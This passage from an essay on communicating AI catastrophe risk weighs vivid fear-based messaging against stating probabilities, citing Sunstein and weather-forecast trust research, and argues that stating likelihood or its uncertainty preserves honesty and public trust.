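Both techniques change how people react without telling them how likely the harm is. Critics reasonably call this manipulation, because the techniques work equally well for a serious danger and a trivial one. Sunstein notes that insurance companies and environmental groups use frightening images much as lotteries use images of wealth. Anyone who uses a vivid story to correct neglect must already know that people are too calm, and experts disagree about whether people are too calm about AI catastrophe.

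Campaigners can reply that plain language isn't neutral either. A reader who sees "a 5% chance of human extinction" and feels nothing may not have grasped what extinction would mean. A concrete description can help her understand how bad an outcome would be, but it isn't evidence of how likely that outcome is.

A vivid message is easier to defend when it describes the harm accurately and includes either its probability or a statement that the probability is unknown. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories of present harms, regardless of how common those harms are. A campaigner who follows that advice could at least tell readers that the story is one case and that nobody has measured how often such cases happen. If adding this would make the message ineffective, the message probably relies on a false impression.

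Critics also warn that the public will stop listening if a frightening forecast doesn't come true. A forecast that gives an AI takeover a 10% chance can be sound even if no takeover happens, but people who remember the takeover scenario and forget the 10% will probably feel misled.

Evidence from weather forecasting suggests that stating the probability helps. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people read a series of forecasts and decide whether to treat roads against ice. More false alarms somewhat reduced trust, while adding the probability of freezing made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. However, these people could check many forecasts against what happened, which nobody will be able to do with forecasts of AI catastrophe.

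Understating a danger can also reduce trust. If officials call AI safe and a serious accident follows, people will have good reason to doubt their next reassurance. Giving a probability and a deadline protects communicators on both sides of the argument, because people can later see what each side predicted.
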